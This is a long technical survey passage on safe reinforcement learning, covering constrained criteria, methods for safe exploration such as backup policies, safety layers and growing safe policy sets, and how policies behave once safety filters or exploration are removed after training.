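According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), hard constraints in the later sense are appropriate when a single violation would be catastrophic, but they require accurate models and can make the agent overly cautious. The review considers soft constraints appropriate for simulation, preferences, and violations the system can recover from, such as briefly going slightly too fast. It recommends combining the two, using soft penalties during training and a hard filter when the agent acts.

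### Objections to constrained criteria

García and Fernández consider constraints an intuitively natural way to make exploration safe, but one of their objections is that the designer must choose the right limit, since a wrong one makes the agent too risky or too cautious. This applies to every kind of constraint. A limit is easier to interpret than a penalty, though, because it has the same units as the cost, such as crashes per episode. The multiplier also helps the designer choose. The robot's best return under a limit $d$ is $4 + 20d$ for any $d$ up to 0.3, so the multiplier of 20 is the number of points gained per additional permitted crash. Raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 adds 0.2 points, and the designer can decide whether that is worth the extra crashes.

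If the designer cannot state the cost or the limit, the agent can try to infer them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes a way to learn both from preferences. The inferred constraint can be wrong if the preferences are misleading or do not cover the relevant dangers.

García and Fernández also object that constrained methods do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. This is true of limits on average return, variance or total cost. A limit at every step addresses the problem, provided that the agent can keep to it while learning. Wachi and colleagues list eight methods for almost-sure limits at every step with a fixed threshold, and seven of them guarantee safety during training. The two methods they list for almost-sure limits on total cost guarantee it only after convergence. For those two, "probability one" applies only to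 the finished policy, so accidents may still happen during training. Sootla and colleagues, who developed one of them, accept that an agent without a model of its environment will almost certainly enter unsafe regions while it learns.

Another objection is that these criteria measure risk by the return or its variance, which is unsuitable for most dangerous tasks. Most later work avoids this by measuring risk with a separate cost. García and Fernández's survey already includes an exception, a tax collection system that Abe and colleagues built for New York State. Its legal, business and resource constraints did not have to be expressed as limits on the return or its variance.

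García and Fernández warn that many constrained problems are computationally intractable. Linear programming can handle a limit on expected cost when there are few states and actions and the transition probabilities are known. Chance constraints are generally harder, and Wachi and colleagues report that most methods for them rely on approximations or extra assumptions. Replacing a chance constraint with a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps makes the problem easier and still guarantees the required probability of staying safe, but it can exclude good policies that the original constraint would allow.

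## What must be known in advance to keep a constraint while learning?

The "Heaven or Hell" world showed that an agent can't reliably avoid a danger it knows nothing about. For the agent to keep a constraint from its first step, the designer has to give it some knowledge in advance.

A method can start with a belief about the terrain, recordings of the system in operation, a controller that can take over, or a few policies already known to be safe. The less it starts with, the weaker its guarantees usually are.

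### Being able to return home

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel reject the common assumption that an agent can always recover from its mistakes, because most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them properly. When people learn, they try to avoid mistakes they can't recover from. A novice pilot lifts a model helicopter just off the ground and puts it right back down, and a skier avoids a slope that leads into a valley with no lift.

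Moldovan and Abbeel's agent starts with a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each way the world might work. For example, the agent might consider five heights equally likely for a square it has not seen. What it learns about one place can change its belief about another, so it can find out about a danger before reaching it.

The agent leaves its home state $s_0$ and follows an outbound policy $\pi_o$ until someone recalls it at a random time $T$. The outbound policy is *$\delta$-safe* if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ that would then bring the agent home with probability at least $\delta$:

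$$\exists\,\pi_r:\quad \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\pi_o}\big[\,P(\text{reach } s_0 \mid S_T,\pi_r)\,\big] \;\ge\; \delta$$

Here $\beta$ is the belief and $S_T$ is the state at the moment of recall. The average covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the world. Moldovan and Abbeel let the user choose $\delta$ because requiring certainty would rule out almost everything. For example, there is always a tiny chance that a run of bad luck will wreck a helicopter.

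The agent must use the same return policy in every world it considers possible. Suppose the way home is either the upper or the lower path, with equal probability, and the agent can't recover from a wrong turn. A way home exists in both worlds, but the agent doesn't know which path to take, so its chance of getting back is only 50%.

The agent also cannot simply plan with the average of the possible worlds. Suppose the way home leads through a gate that is either always open or always stuck, with equal probability. The agent gets through with probability 50%, however often it tries. In the average world, the gate opens on half of all attempts, so the agent gets through within ten attempts with probability 99.9%. Moldovan and Abbeel criticise the method by Geramifard and colleagues for this reason, because it uses a single best estimate to assess safety without accounting for the uncertainty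 of that estimate.

### Why a single action is neither safe nor unsafe

A designer can't always enforce safety by marking certain states and actions as unsafe and forbidding them, because whether they are safe can depend on what the agent does next and how often it comes back. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which two policies start with the same action and pass through the same state, but one is safe at a level of 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a state with no exit.

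Thin ice is another example. Suppose the ice lies next to the agent's home and breaks on 5% of crossings. The agent survives one round trip with probability 90%, two with 81% and three with 74%. If $\delta = 0.8$ and the recall comes after the last trip, a policy of two trips is safe but a policy of three is not, although both repeat the same crossings. An action filter could enforce this limit only if it also counted the crossings.

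### A stricter condition that a computer can check

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether $\delta$-safe policies exist is NP-hard in general. Their proof uses 3SAT, the standard logic problem of determining whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition has a form such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true".

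In the proof, the way home has one stage for each condition, and each stage has three cells, one for each part of the condition. The agent can leave a cell only if its part is true. The agent doesn't know the variables' values and treats every combination of values as equally likely. It therefore has some chance of returning from an outward trip exactly when at least one combination meets all the conditions. An algorithm that could always recognise safe trips could therefore solve 3SAT, which no known algorithm can do in polynomial time.

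Moldovan and Abbeel get around this by using a stricter condition that is easier to check. They go back to the average world but subtract a penalty for uncertainty each time the agent acts:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\min\big(0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

Here $\bar P$ is the average transition probability under the belief. The penalty is zero when the agent knows exactly what an action does and negative otherwise. The penalised chance of returning is provably never higher than the true one, so a policy that satisfies the stricter constraint is also $\delta$-safe.

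For a gate that is open with probability $q$ and otherwise stuck, the penalty is $-2q(1-q)$ per attempt. If $v$ is the penalised chance of getting home by trying repeatedly, then

$$v = q + (1-q)\,v - 2q(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = 2q-1$$

The calculation doubles the chance of being stuck. If the true chance of a way back is $q = 0.8$, it gives 0.6, and if $q = 0.5$, it gives zero. In the grid world from an earlier section, where a move east left a way back with probability 0.8, the agent therefore stays put even at $\delta = 0.7$. Moldovan and Abbeel found that half the penalty would have been enough in their grid worlds.

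With this condition, the agent can plan in two steps:

1. It finds the return policy with the highest penalised chance of getting home. This gives a value $v(s)$ for every state.
2. It finds the outbound policy that maximises reward plus an exploration bonus, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_o}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big((1-\gamma)\,v(S_t) + \gamma\,\sigma(S_t,A_t)\big)\Big] \ge \delta$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ is the probability that the recall comes at step $t$. Ordinary planning can find the return policy, and the outbound policy solves a constrained Markov decision process. Linear programming can solve both problems. After each action, the agent updates its belief and plans again. The solution often chooses at random among several actions, which sometimes made the agent wander, so Moldovan and Abbeel have it take the safest of those actions.

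The bonus in the second step biases exploration, but it only affects the ranking of policies that already meet the safety condition. A larger bonus can change which safe policy the agent picks but can't make an unsafe one acceptable.

The guarantee depends on the belief being right. It also applies to each plan separately, not to the whole exploration, because the published algorithm treats the agent's current position as home each time it plans. If ten successive plans each carried an independent 2% risk of no return, the agent would have an 18% chance of getting stuck.

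### Grid worlds and Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the method on grids whose squares have random heights from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any distance but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares. Without the constraint, an explorer given a bonus for uncovering new squares often drops into a hole and gets stuck. The safe explorer at first refuses one such drop because it knows no way back, but takes it after seeing more of the map. In randomly generated grids, the safe explorer uncovered a larger share of the squares.

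The second test used real elevation data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The simulated rover moves between squares 20 metres wide. It can go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it can easily enter a crater it can't leave. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell over 15,000 steps.

| Safety level $\delta$ | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) | Planning time per step |
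|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover without a constraint soon got stuck in a crater. Even the most cautious of the others learned more than twice as much, and the one with $\delta = 0.70$ learned eleven times as much. Safety helped exploration here because a stuck rover learns nothing more. But a looser limit still helped, and at $\delta = 1$ the rover could not explore safely at all. When Moldovan and Abbeel imposed $\delta = 0.98$ on the average world without the penalty, the rover did as badly as with no constraint.

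### Starting with nothing but a failure signal

Bharadhwaj and colleagues assume much less. Their agent needs only a signal that is 1 when it has failed and 0 otherwise, with no map, model or safe controller. They accept that it must fail a few times before it can learn to avoid failure.

The safety critic overestimates risk because its training includes an extra term that raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. Actions that the agent now favours but has rarely tried therefore get a higher risk estimate than they would without this term.

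The agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out if its estimated risk is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times. If no draw passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even though that risk is above the threshold, because it always has to do something and the method has no backup policy.

This happens most easily when the agent has been failing often. The threshold is $\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat V)$, where $\chi$ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and $\hat V$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent failure rate was 5%, the threshold is negative, so no estimated probability can pass and the agent always takes the least risky of its 100 draws.

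The agent also limits risk when it updates its policy, using a Lagrange multiplier and a cap $\kappa$ on how much the policy may change at once. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each new policy satisfies

$$P(\text{failure}) \;\le\; \chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The term $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and $\Delta$ is the amount by which the critic overestimates risk. The last term allows for the change in policy, where $\epsilon_C$ is how much the new policy's actions can alter the risk in any one state. This term can be large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.001$, it is 1.4, and a bound above 1 does not restrict a probability. The critic would have to overestimate risk by 0.014 to cancel it.

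In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method cut the failure rate by up to half compared with earlier methods. With $\chi = 0$, the agents still failed quite often early in training, when the critic was inaccurate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove that if $\chi$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, the total number of failures grows only with the square root of the amount of training data, so failures become rarer but can still occur.

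### A backup policy that takes over

With a known safe controller, an agent doesn't have to learn everything from failures. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, introduce SAILR, a method that uses such a controller as a backup. The backup policy $\mu$ must be safe from the starting state with high probability, but it doesn't have to be safe from every state or earn any reward. For a robot that must stay inside a fixed area, Wagener and colleagues use a backup that just brakes.

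SAILR also needs an estimate $\bar Q(s,a)$ of the probability of failure if the agent takes action $a$ and the backup acts from then on. The backup takes over when the proposed action is clearly worse than the backup's own:

$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta$$

Unlike a fixed threshold, this comparison never blocks every action when $\eta \ge 0$. Suppose the backup would fail 90% of the time from the robot's current position, and one of the agent's actions would lower this to 85%. A filter that blocks every action with a risk above 10% would block them all, but SAILR allows the better action. It therefore doesn't need the special rule that Bharadhwaj and colleagues added for states where every action is blocked.

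If the estimate is exact and $\eta = 0$, the agent and backup together fail no more often than the backup would alone. In general, Wagener and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{failure during training}) \;\le\; \bar Q(s_0,\mu) + \frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

where later failures count for less because of discounting, and $\sigma$ allows for errors in the estimate. Suppose the backup fails in 1% of episodes, the estimate has no error and $\gamma = 0.99$. An allowance of only $\eta = 0.001$ then raises the bound from 1% to 11%, since the agent may use that allowance at every step.

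For the learner, each intervention ends the episode with a penalty of −1. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy, with no multiplier to adjust. Like the penalties Hamilton and colleagues tried, this one discourages the policy from proposing unsafe actions.

The agent can't learn from states the backup prevents it from visiting. If the best policy would trigger the backup with probability $P$, the lost return is at most $2P/(1-\gamma)$ plus the learning algorithm's own shortfall. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the return is at most 100. A 5% chance of intervention can then reduce the return by up to 10, and above 50% the bound is useless because it exceeds 100. Wagener and colleagues suggest using new data to improve the estimate so that the backup intervenes less, but they don't prove that the chance of intervention shrinks to zero.

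### Correcting the action

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) replaces the backup with a small correction to the agent's action. The method suits systems with a measurable safety signal that must stay below a limit $C$, such as the temperature in a data centre. It needs recordings of single steps, which can come from any mix of human operators and old software. It also assumes that actions take effect quickly enough for the agent to avoid a violation one or a few steps before it would happen.

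From the recordings, a neural network learns how sensitive the signal is to each part of the action. The predicted signal after action $a$ is

$$c(s,a) \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a$$

where $\bar c(s)$ is the current reading and $g(s)$ is the network's output. If the prediction exceeds the limit, a *safety layer* replaces the action with the closest one that meets it:

$$a^{*} = a - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\bar c(s) + g(s)^{\top}a - C}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\right)$$

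Suppose a room is at 26°C with a limit of 27°C, and two controls raise the temperature by 2°C and 1°C per unit. The agent proposes 1 unit of the first and 0.5 of the second, which would bring the room to 28.5°C. The excess is 1.5 and $g^{\top}g$ is 5, so $\lambda = 0.3$. The corrected action is 0.4 units of the first and 0.2 of the second, which brings the room to the 27°C limit.

The formula is exact if the linear model is right and no more than one limit matters at a time. The second condition may not hold when an agent is in a corner, close to two walls, although this caused no trouble in the experiments. Dalal and colleagues do not prove that the agent never breaks a limit in the real system, but agents with the safety layer had no violations in four simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. The tasks involved steering a ball or a spaceship without touching the boundaries, and the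 layer began correcting some distance before the edge to allow for momentum.

That count of zero excludes any violations during data collection. For each task, Dalal and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions, which could end in a violation. They explain that in a real plant, a conservative controller would step in before serious damage. They also found that a more accurate model didn't always make a better safety layer. When they repeated one random action throughout each episode, the network predicted the signal better but protected the agent less well, because the data was less varied.

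Dalal and colleagues also tried penalizing agents for coming close to the boundaries, using six widths for the penalty zone. With all six, a significant share of episodes still ended in violations. In the spaceship tasks, only agents with the safety layer learned to reach the target. The others kept hitting walls and starting over, much as Moldovan and Abbeel's unconstrained rover stayed in its crater.

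### Growing a set of safe policies

The agent can also start with a few policies known to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or demonstrations. *ActSafe* combines them with a model of the world that estimates its own uncertainty. It permits a policy only if the policy's expected cost is within the limit in every version of the world that fits the data so far.

Suppose the limit is 0.1 crashes per episode. The agent may use a policy whose expected crashes range from 0.02 to 0.08 across the plausible worlds, but not one whose range is 0.05 to 0.15, even if the true figure is 0.07. More data might narrow the second range to 0.06–0.09, and the agent could then use that policy too.

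The agent first looks for uncertainty and ignores reward, because pursuing reward from the start might never produce the data needed to prove a better policy safe. After a fixed number of episodes, once the set of policies known to be safe has grown, the agent switches to maximising reward. *ActSafe* proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. It also proves that the agent finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach by expanding the set. The proof assumes that the world changes smoothly, with known bounds on how fast, and that the true world is among the plausible ones.

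With a Gaussian process, a statistical model that suits small problems, the agent learned pendulum and cart-pole tasks without incurring any cost. A version that relied on the model's average prediction did incur costs. For tasks with camera images, the agent used neural networks, which can't predict danger while their weights are random, so it had a warm-up of 200,000 steps, less than 5% of its data, without any safety penalty. After the warm-up it broke the limit much less than the other methods, but the proof doesn't cover these networks.

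The agent may perform badly until the separate exploration phase ends. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) combines the phases in a method called SOOPER. It starts from a cautious *prior policy*, trained on old data or in an imperfect simulator. The prior must keep the constraint in every world that the agent considers plausible at the start. The proof also assumes that, from any state, the prior's expected cost is no higher than that of the best permitted policy. This is a stronger requirement than SAILR's, whose backup policy only has to be safe from the starting state.

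At each step, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred to a pessimistic estimate of what it would still incur by taking its proposed action and then following the prior. If the total is below the budget $d$, it goes ahead:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^{\tau} c_\tau}_{\text{cost so far}} \;+\; \gamma^t\,\underbrace{Q_c(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{cost still to come}} \;<\; d$$

The prior takes over when the cost already incurred plus the estimated future cost of the agent's action would exceed the budget. Ignoring discounting, if the budget is 10 and the agent has already incurred 4, it can take an action with an estimated future cost of 5 but not one with 7. Early on, the estimates include a large margin for uncertainty, so the prior acts often. As the model improves, the margin shrinks and the agent chooses more of its own actions.

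In SOOPER, the agent practises in its learned model, where unsafe behaviour does no harm. A practice run ends when the prior would take over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have earned. The agent therefore learns to hand over only where it can't safely do better itself. SAILR instead gives a fixed penalty at this point. SOOPER also gives the agent a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which encourages it to explore and expand the safe set while it learns the task.

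Under smoothness and model assumptions like those of *ActSafe*, Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within budget in every episode with probability $1-\delta$. They also prove that the total reward lost during training grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks to zero. *ActSafe*'s guarantee does not cover performance during training.

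In practice, SOOPER estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among a group of neural networks, so the guarantee again holds only as far as that estimate is accurate. In five simulated tasks where the real dynamics differed from those used to train the prior, SOOPER kept the cost within the limit throughout. Wendl and colleagues also used it to train a small remote-controlled race car to drive around three tyres. Across five training runs, the car was earning about twice as much reward as the prior by the end, and the measured cost stayed within the constraint.

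### Hoping for reward and low cost

The bonuses in these methods favour places the agent knows little about. The data-collecting policy in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, described earlier, instead favours actions that might have high reward and low cost.

Suppose an action's value lies between 4 and 8, its cost lies between 6 and 14, and the cost limit is 10. The optimistic policy uses a value of 8 and a cost of 6, so it favours trying the action. *ActSafe* would rule out a policy with that range of costs because the highest plausible cost, 14, exceeds the limit. If the lowest plausible cost were 12, even the optimistic policy would shift towards lower-cost actions.

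This optimistic bias about cost makes violations more likely while the agent collects data, though it doesn't change which policies ultimately count as acceptable. It is a poor fit for a robot whose first mistake would destroy it.

### Limits that hold at every step

*ActSafe* and SOOPER limit the expected cost of an episode. A rule such as "never touch a pedestrian" has to hold at every step, which requires the agent to know more. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) describes LSVI-NEW, an algorithm that satisfies such a constraint throughout learning.

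The agent starts out knowing one safe way to get through an episode and what it costs at each step. It also has a list of the states each action could lead to, but doesn't know how likely they are. Shi and colleagues explain that the agent needs this list because it may end up in an unsafe state that the list leaves out. If the list includes an unsafe state that can't occur, the agent may never take the best action.

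LSVI-NEW estimates costs pessimistically and works backwards from the last step of the episode. It permits an action only if

- the highest plausible cost is within the limit for every state the action could lead to, and
- each of those states still has a permitted action at the next step.

The second condition covers dangers several steps away. In one of Shi and colleagues' diagrams, an action at step 3 is harmless in itself but makes an unsafe state at step 5 unavoidable. The agent works backwards from the unsafe state, ruling out the states at step 4 that lead to it and then the action at step 3.

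Here too, bonuses for uncertainty, including uncertainty about later steps, bias the agent's choice among the permitted actions. Shi and colleagues prove that with probability $1-p$ the agent stays within the limit at every step of every episode. They also assume that costs and transition probabilities are linear in known features, and that similar safe actions have similar rewards and consequences.

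The agent learns more slowly if its starting behaviour is close to the limit, because it has less room to experiment. Shi and colleagues show that this is unavoidable, since for any safe algorithm the lost reward can be at least proportional to $1/\Delta_c^2$, where $\Delta_c$ is essentially the starting margin. Halving the margin quadruples this lower bound.

Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, drop the requirement for known safe behaviour. Their algorithm, LSVI-AE, assumes that every state has at least one safe action but doesn't know which. Since it can't avoid violations altogether, it tries to get them over with early. It chooses the action that maximises

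$$Q(s,a) - Z\,\max\big(0,\ \hat g(s,a)\big)$$

where $\hat g$ is an optimistic estimate of how far the action exceeds the limit. An action that might be safe carries no penalty, so the agent tries it. The weight $Z$ rises with every violation and also has a minimum that increases with each episode, so actions that have proved unsafe soon become very unattractive.

Wei and colleagues add up every excess over the limit, without letting safe steps cancel unsafe ones. They prove that this total grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, $K$. At that rate, a total of 20 after 100 episodes would reach 200 after 10,000, and the average per episode would fall from 0.2 to 0.02. They also prove a lower bound that grows at the same rate, so no algorithm can improve on the square root without further assumptions.

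| | LSVI-NEW | LSVI-AE |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour known at the start | One complete route, with its costs | None |
| Possible next states | Known | Not needed |
| States without any safe action | May exist, and the agent must avoid them | Assumed not to exist |
| Cost function | Linear in known features | Linear, or from a broader class of smooth functions |
| Unknown costs | Assumed high | Assumed low |
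| Violations | None, with probability $1-p$ | Total excess grows roughly with $\sqrt{K}$ |

The two algorithms treat untried actions in opposite ways because only LSVI-NEW has a known safe alternative. LSVI-AE also assumes that every state has a safe action, so the agent can behave safely again right after a violation. This holds for a data centre that runs slightly too warm for a minute, but a helicopter cannot recover from a crash, so its designer would have to supply the safe route that LSVI-NEW starts from.

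## What stays safe once training ends?

An agent can train without an accident and still learn a policy that causes one. After training, the designer usually stops exploration and may also remove the risk measure or the action filter. The policy's safety then depends only on what the agent has learned, and some methods protect the agent so well during training that it learns little about danger.

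### Q-learning under a biased behaviour policy

Because Q-learning's target doesn't depend on what the agent does next, the behaviour policy affects only which estimates the agent updates and how often. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, explain that tabular Q-learning reaches the optimal values even if the agent acts completely at random, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. A cautious agent and a reckless one therefore learn the same values and, apart from ties, the same greedy policy.

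In the cliff world, that policy follows the edge, however carefully the agent explored. As with the risky shortcut, the designer would have to change the reward to get a more cautious policy.

A strong bias can also leave the table incomplete. Suppose all estimates start at zero and the agent subtracts 200 points from the estimate for every step into the cliff when it chooses an action. At a temperature of 1, it almost never takes such a step, so those estimates stay at zero while the estimates for all other moves become negative. If the designer then removes this bias, the steps into the cliff have the highest values in their cells, and the greedy agent walks straight from the start into the cliff. The zeros also distort the rest of the table, because Q-learning uses the highest estimate in a cell as the value of reaching it. Low initial values for the dangerous steps would prevent both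 problems.

### What Sarsa learns from its own mistakes

As the first section showed, Sarsa learns the detour along the top row when $\epsilon$ stays at 0.1, while Q-learning learns the edge route. Once the designer turns exploration off, neither agent falls, and the detour only adds four moves.

The difference matters if the world later becomes less predictable. If rain makes 10% of moves go in a random direction, the Q-learning agent falls on about one attempt in four. The Sarsa agent falls on fewer than 3% of attempts, nearly always from the starting cell, which is next to the cliff. Sarsa's policy works well here because the rain has the same effect as the exploration used in training. A steady wind towards the cliff might still carry the agent over.

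Sarsa returns to the edge route if exploration fades slowly enough. More generally, Singh and colleagues prove that Sarsa converges to the optimal policy if the agent tries every action infinitely often in every state it keeps visiting and becomes greedy in the limit. If exploration never fades, Sarsa can at best find the policy that is optimal for an agent that must keep exploring.

Singh and colleagues give an example with three states in which the better of two actions depends on whether the agent explores. Without exploration, the first action is worth 75.8 and the second 74.9. If the agent explores half the time, it sometimes makes a later move that lowers its return, and the first action is then worth 58.6 and the second 58.8.

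A safety bias can therefore make Sarsa's final policy less cautious. Suppose a risk measure keeps the agent from stepping into the cliff during training, and low initial values keep it from doing so afterwards. Random moves then delay it by only a step or two, so Sarsa learns the edge route. In the rain, this agent falls as often as the Q-learning agent because it never fell during training and so never learned to keep its distance.

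### Does controllability leave the optimal values alone?

Gehring and Precup's claim that controllability does not distort the optimal values does not hold for their own experiments, which used Sarsa with a fixed weight on controllability.

Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed 9 points or continue to a second choice. There, one action always gives 8 points and the other gives 5 or 15 with equal probability. The variable action gives 10 points on average, but its prediction errors average 5 points. With a weight of 1 on controllability, its score is 5, so the agent prefers the steady 8. Ignoring random moves, Sarsa estimates the value of continuing as 8, while Q-learning estimates it as 10.

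If the designer sets the weight to zero and stops training, the Q-learning agent continues and earns 10 on average. The Sarsa agent takes the 9 points because, although its values for the last two actions are correct, it still values continuing as though it would then choose the steady action.

Gehring and Precup acknowledge that the influence of controllability would have to shrink over time for the agent to become optimal in the limit, but they consider the required schedule impractical and do not test it. Their claim is therefore right for Q-learning with enough coverage, or for Sarsa if both the bias and the random exploration fade slowly enough. A weaker version also holds for their own agents, because the values are stored separately from controllability. A designer can lower the weight on controllability and continue training, and the values can recover.

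### Planning for exploration on purpose

A designer can make this kind of caution an explicit goal. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, look for the best policy $\pi$ for an agent that follows another policy $\pi_0$ with probability $\alpha$ at every step:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad a_t \sim (1-\alpha)\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) + \alpha\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

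If $\pi_0$ picks actions uniformly at random, this is epsilon-greedy exploration with $\epsilon = \alpha$. One of their algorithms changes Q-learning's target to

$$r + \gamma\Big[(1-\alpha)\max_b Q(s',b) + \alpha \sum_b \pi_0(b \mid s')\,Q(s',b)\Big]$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the target for the move along the cliff's edge from the first section is −11.7. Sarsa's target has the same average, but it varies with each random move. Another of their algorithms treats exploration as part of the environment and records the action the agent intended instead of the one it carried out.

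Shani and colleagues prove that, for the best policy of this kind, reducing $\alpha$ afterwards never lowers the return. The designer can therefore train with exploration and deploy without it. The guarantee does not hold for continuous actions with added Gaussian noise, where removing the noise can make the policy worse.

Caution has a price, which Shani and colleagues bound together with the effect of errors in the learned values. Compared with the optimal policy, the exploring agent loses at most

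$$\frac{\alpha L}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2(1-\alpha)\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\delta$ is the error in the values and $L$ is the largest average loss from a single random move in any state. In the cliff world, a random move loses about 27 points on average in the edge cell eight moves from the goal, but 0.75 points in most of the top row. More exploration raises the first term and lowers the second, because the agent relies on its estimates less often.

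In one experiment, a narrow passage beside a cliff joined two halves of a maze. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the best policy was to stay in the first half, collect a small reward and never go to the goal. An agent following this policy stays there even after exploration ends. Shani and colleagues reduced the problem by lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 in and around the passage, but this requires knowing where the danger is.

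The experiments also included five Atari games in which one wrong move can end the episode. After training, the version that records intended actions scored 12,846 in Riverraid and the standard algorithm scored 9,049, but the recording version was no better in Breakout. These are game scores, so they measure safety only indirectly.

### What a constrained policy keeps

A constrained method applies the limit to the policy the agent is learning. If training has converged to a policy within the limit, the designer can discard the multiplier and the cost signal, and the policy still meets the limit in the environment it trained in. Methods such as SOOPER that need a backup policy to take over must keep that backup after training, because it is part of what keeps the system safe.

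A change in the environment can push a trained policy over its safety limit. The delivery robot from an earlier section uses the fast policy A in a third of its episodes, which gives an average of 0.1 crashes per episode, exactly the limit set for training. If a wet floor raises A's crash rate from 30% to 60%, the average doubles to 0.2, because the frozen policy keeps using A just as often.

The method by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keeps updating the multiplier after training, so it could respond if the robot still measures its crashes. With the step size of 10 used earlier, each episode with A now raises the multiplier by 5 and each episode with the slow policy B lowers it by 1. The robot ends up using A in one episode out of six, which brings the average back to 0.1. If the wet floor also made B crash in more than 10% of episodes, no mixture of the two would meet the limit.

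Further training can undo the constraint as well. If the designer sets the multiplier to zero and lets the robot keep learning from reward alone, it goes back to using A every time.

### Taking the filter away

An action filter can keep an agent safe without teaching it to act safely. Suppose a filter in the cliff world replaces every move into the cliff with the next move on the shortest route. On the edge, stepping down then has the same result as going right, so the agent learns the same value for both. The shortest route passes through eleven cells where a move into the cliff is possible. Once the filter is removed, an agent that breaks each tie at random has a one in 2,048 chance of choosing the safe move in all eleven cells, and otherwise it falls.

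Hamilton and colleagues used the pendulum and docking experiments described earlier to study how often this happens. They tested 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, filter and training setup, with ten random seeds for each. The filters differed in how they determined what was safe and how they intervened. *Explicit* filters use a predefined safe region, while *implicit* filters simulate what a backup controller would do. *Simplex* filters switch to the backup controller at the last moment, while *ASIF* filters make the smallest correction that keeps the system safe.

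After training, Hamilton and colleagues tested each agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off. They conclude that agents sometimes come to rely on the filter, and that whether they do depends partly on the random seed. In the docking tasks, a violation is a step on which the spacecraft exceeds a speed limit. The table gives the average number of violations per episode in the two-dimensional task with the filter off, for agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from the actions of its current policy.

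| Training | Explicit simplex | Explicit ASIF | Implicit simplex | Implicit ASIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 132 | 126 | 144 | 144 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Filter, no penalty | 155 | 127 | 148 | 115 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 1.2 | 153 | 148 | 156 |

The first two rows involve no filter during training, so their columns differ only because of variation between runs. Agents trained with a filter and no penalty broke the speed limits about as often as agents trained with no protection. Penalizing interventions solved the problem with the explicit simplex filter but not with the other three filters.

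The small penalty for interventions may explain part of this. Hamilton and colleagues deducted 0.001 points for each intervention but at least 0.1 points for each violation. An agent could therefore rely on the filter 150 times and lose only 0.15 points, while docking earned a full point. They leave the effect of larger penalties to future work.

An agent can depend on the filter for safety even if it succeeds almost as often without it. Agents trained with the explicit simplex filter and no penalty docked in 85% of tests with the filter on and 83% with it off, but with it off they were speeding on about two thirds of all steps. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result in a grid with lava, where an agent trained without a filter earned a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule.

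Hamilton and colleagues also tried recording the filter's correction as though the agent had chosen it. In the pendulum task, PPO agents trained this way kept the pendulum upright for all 200 steps with the filter on but only about 65 with it off. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains that an algorithm like PPO has to learn from the action it proposed, while algorithms that can learn from another policy's data may use the corrected action.

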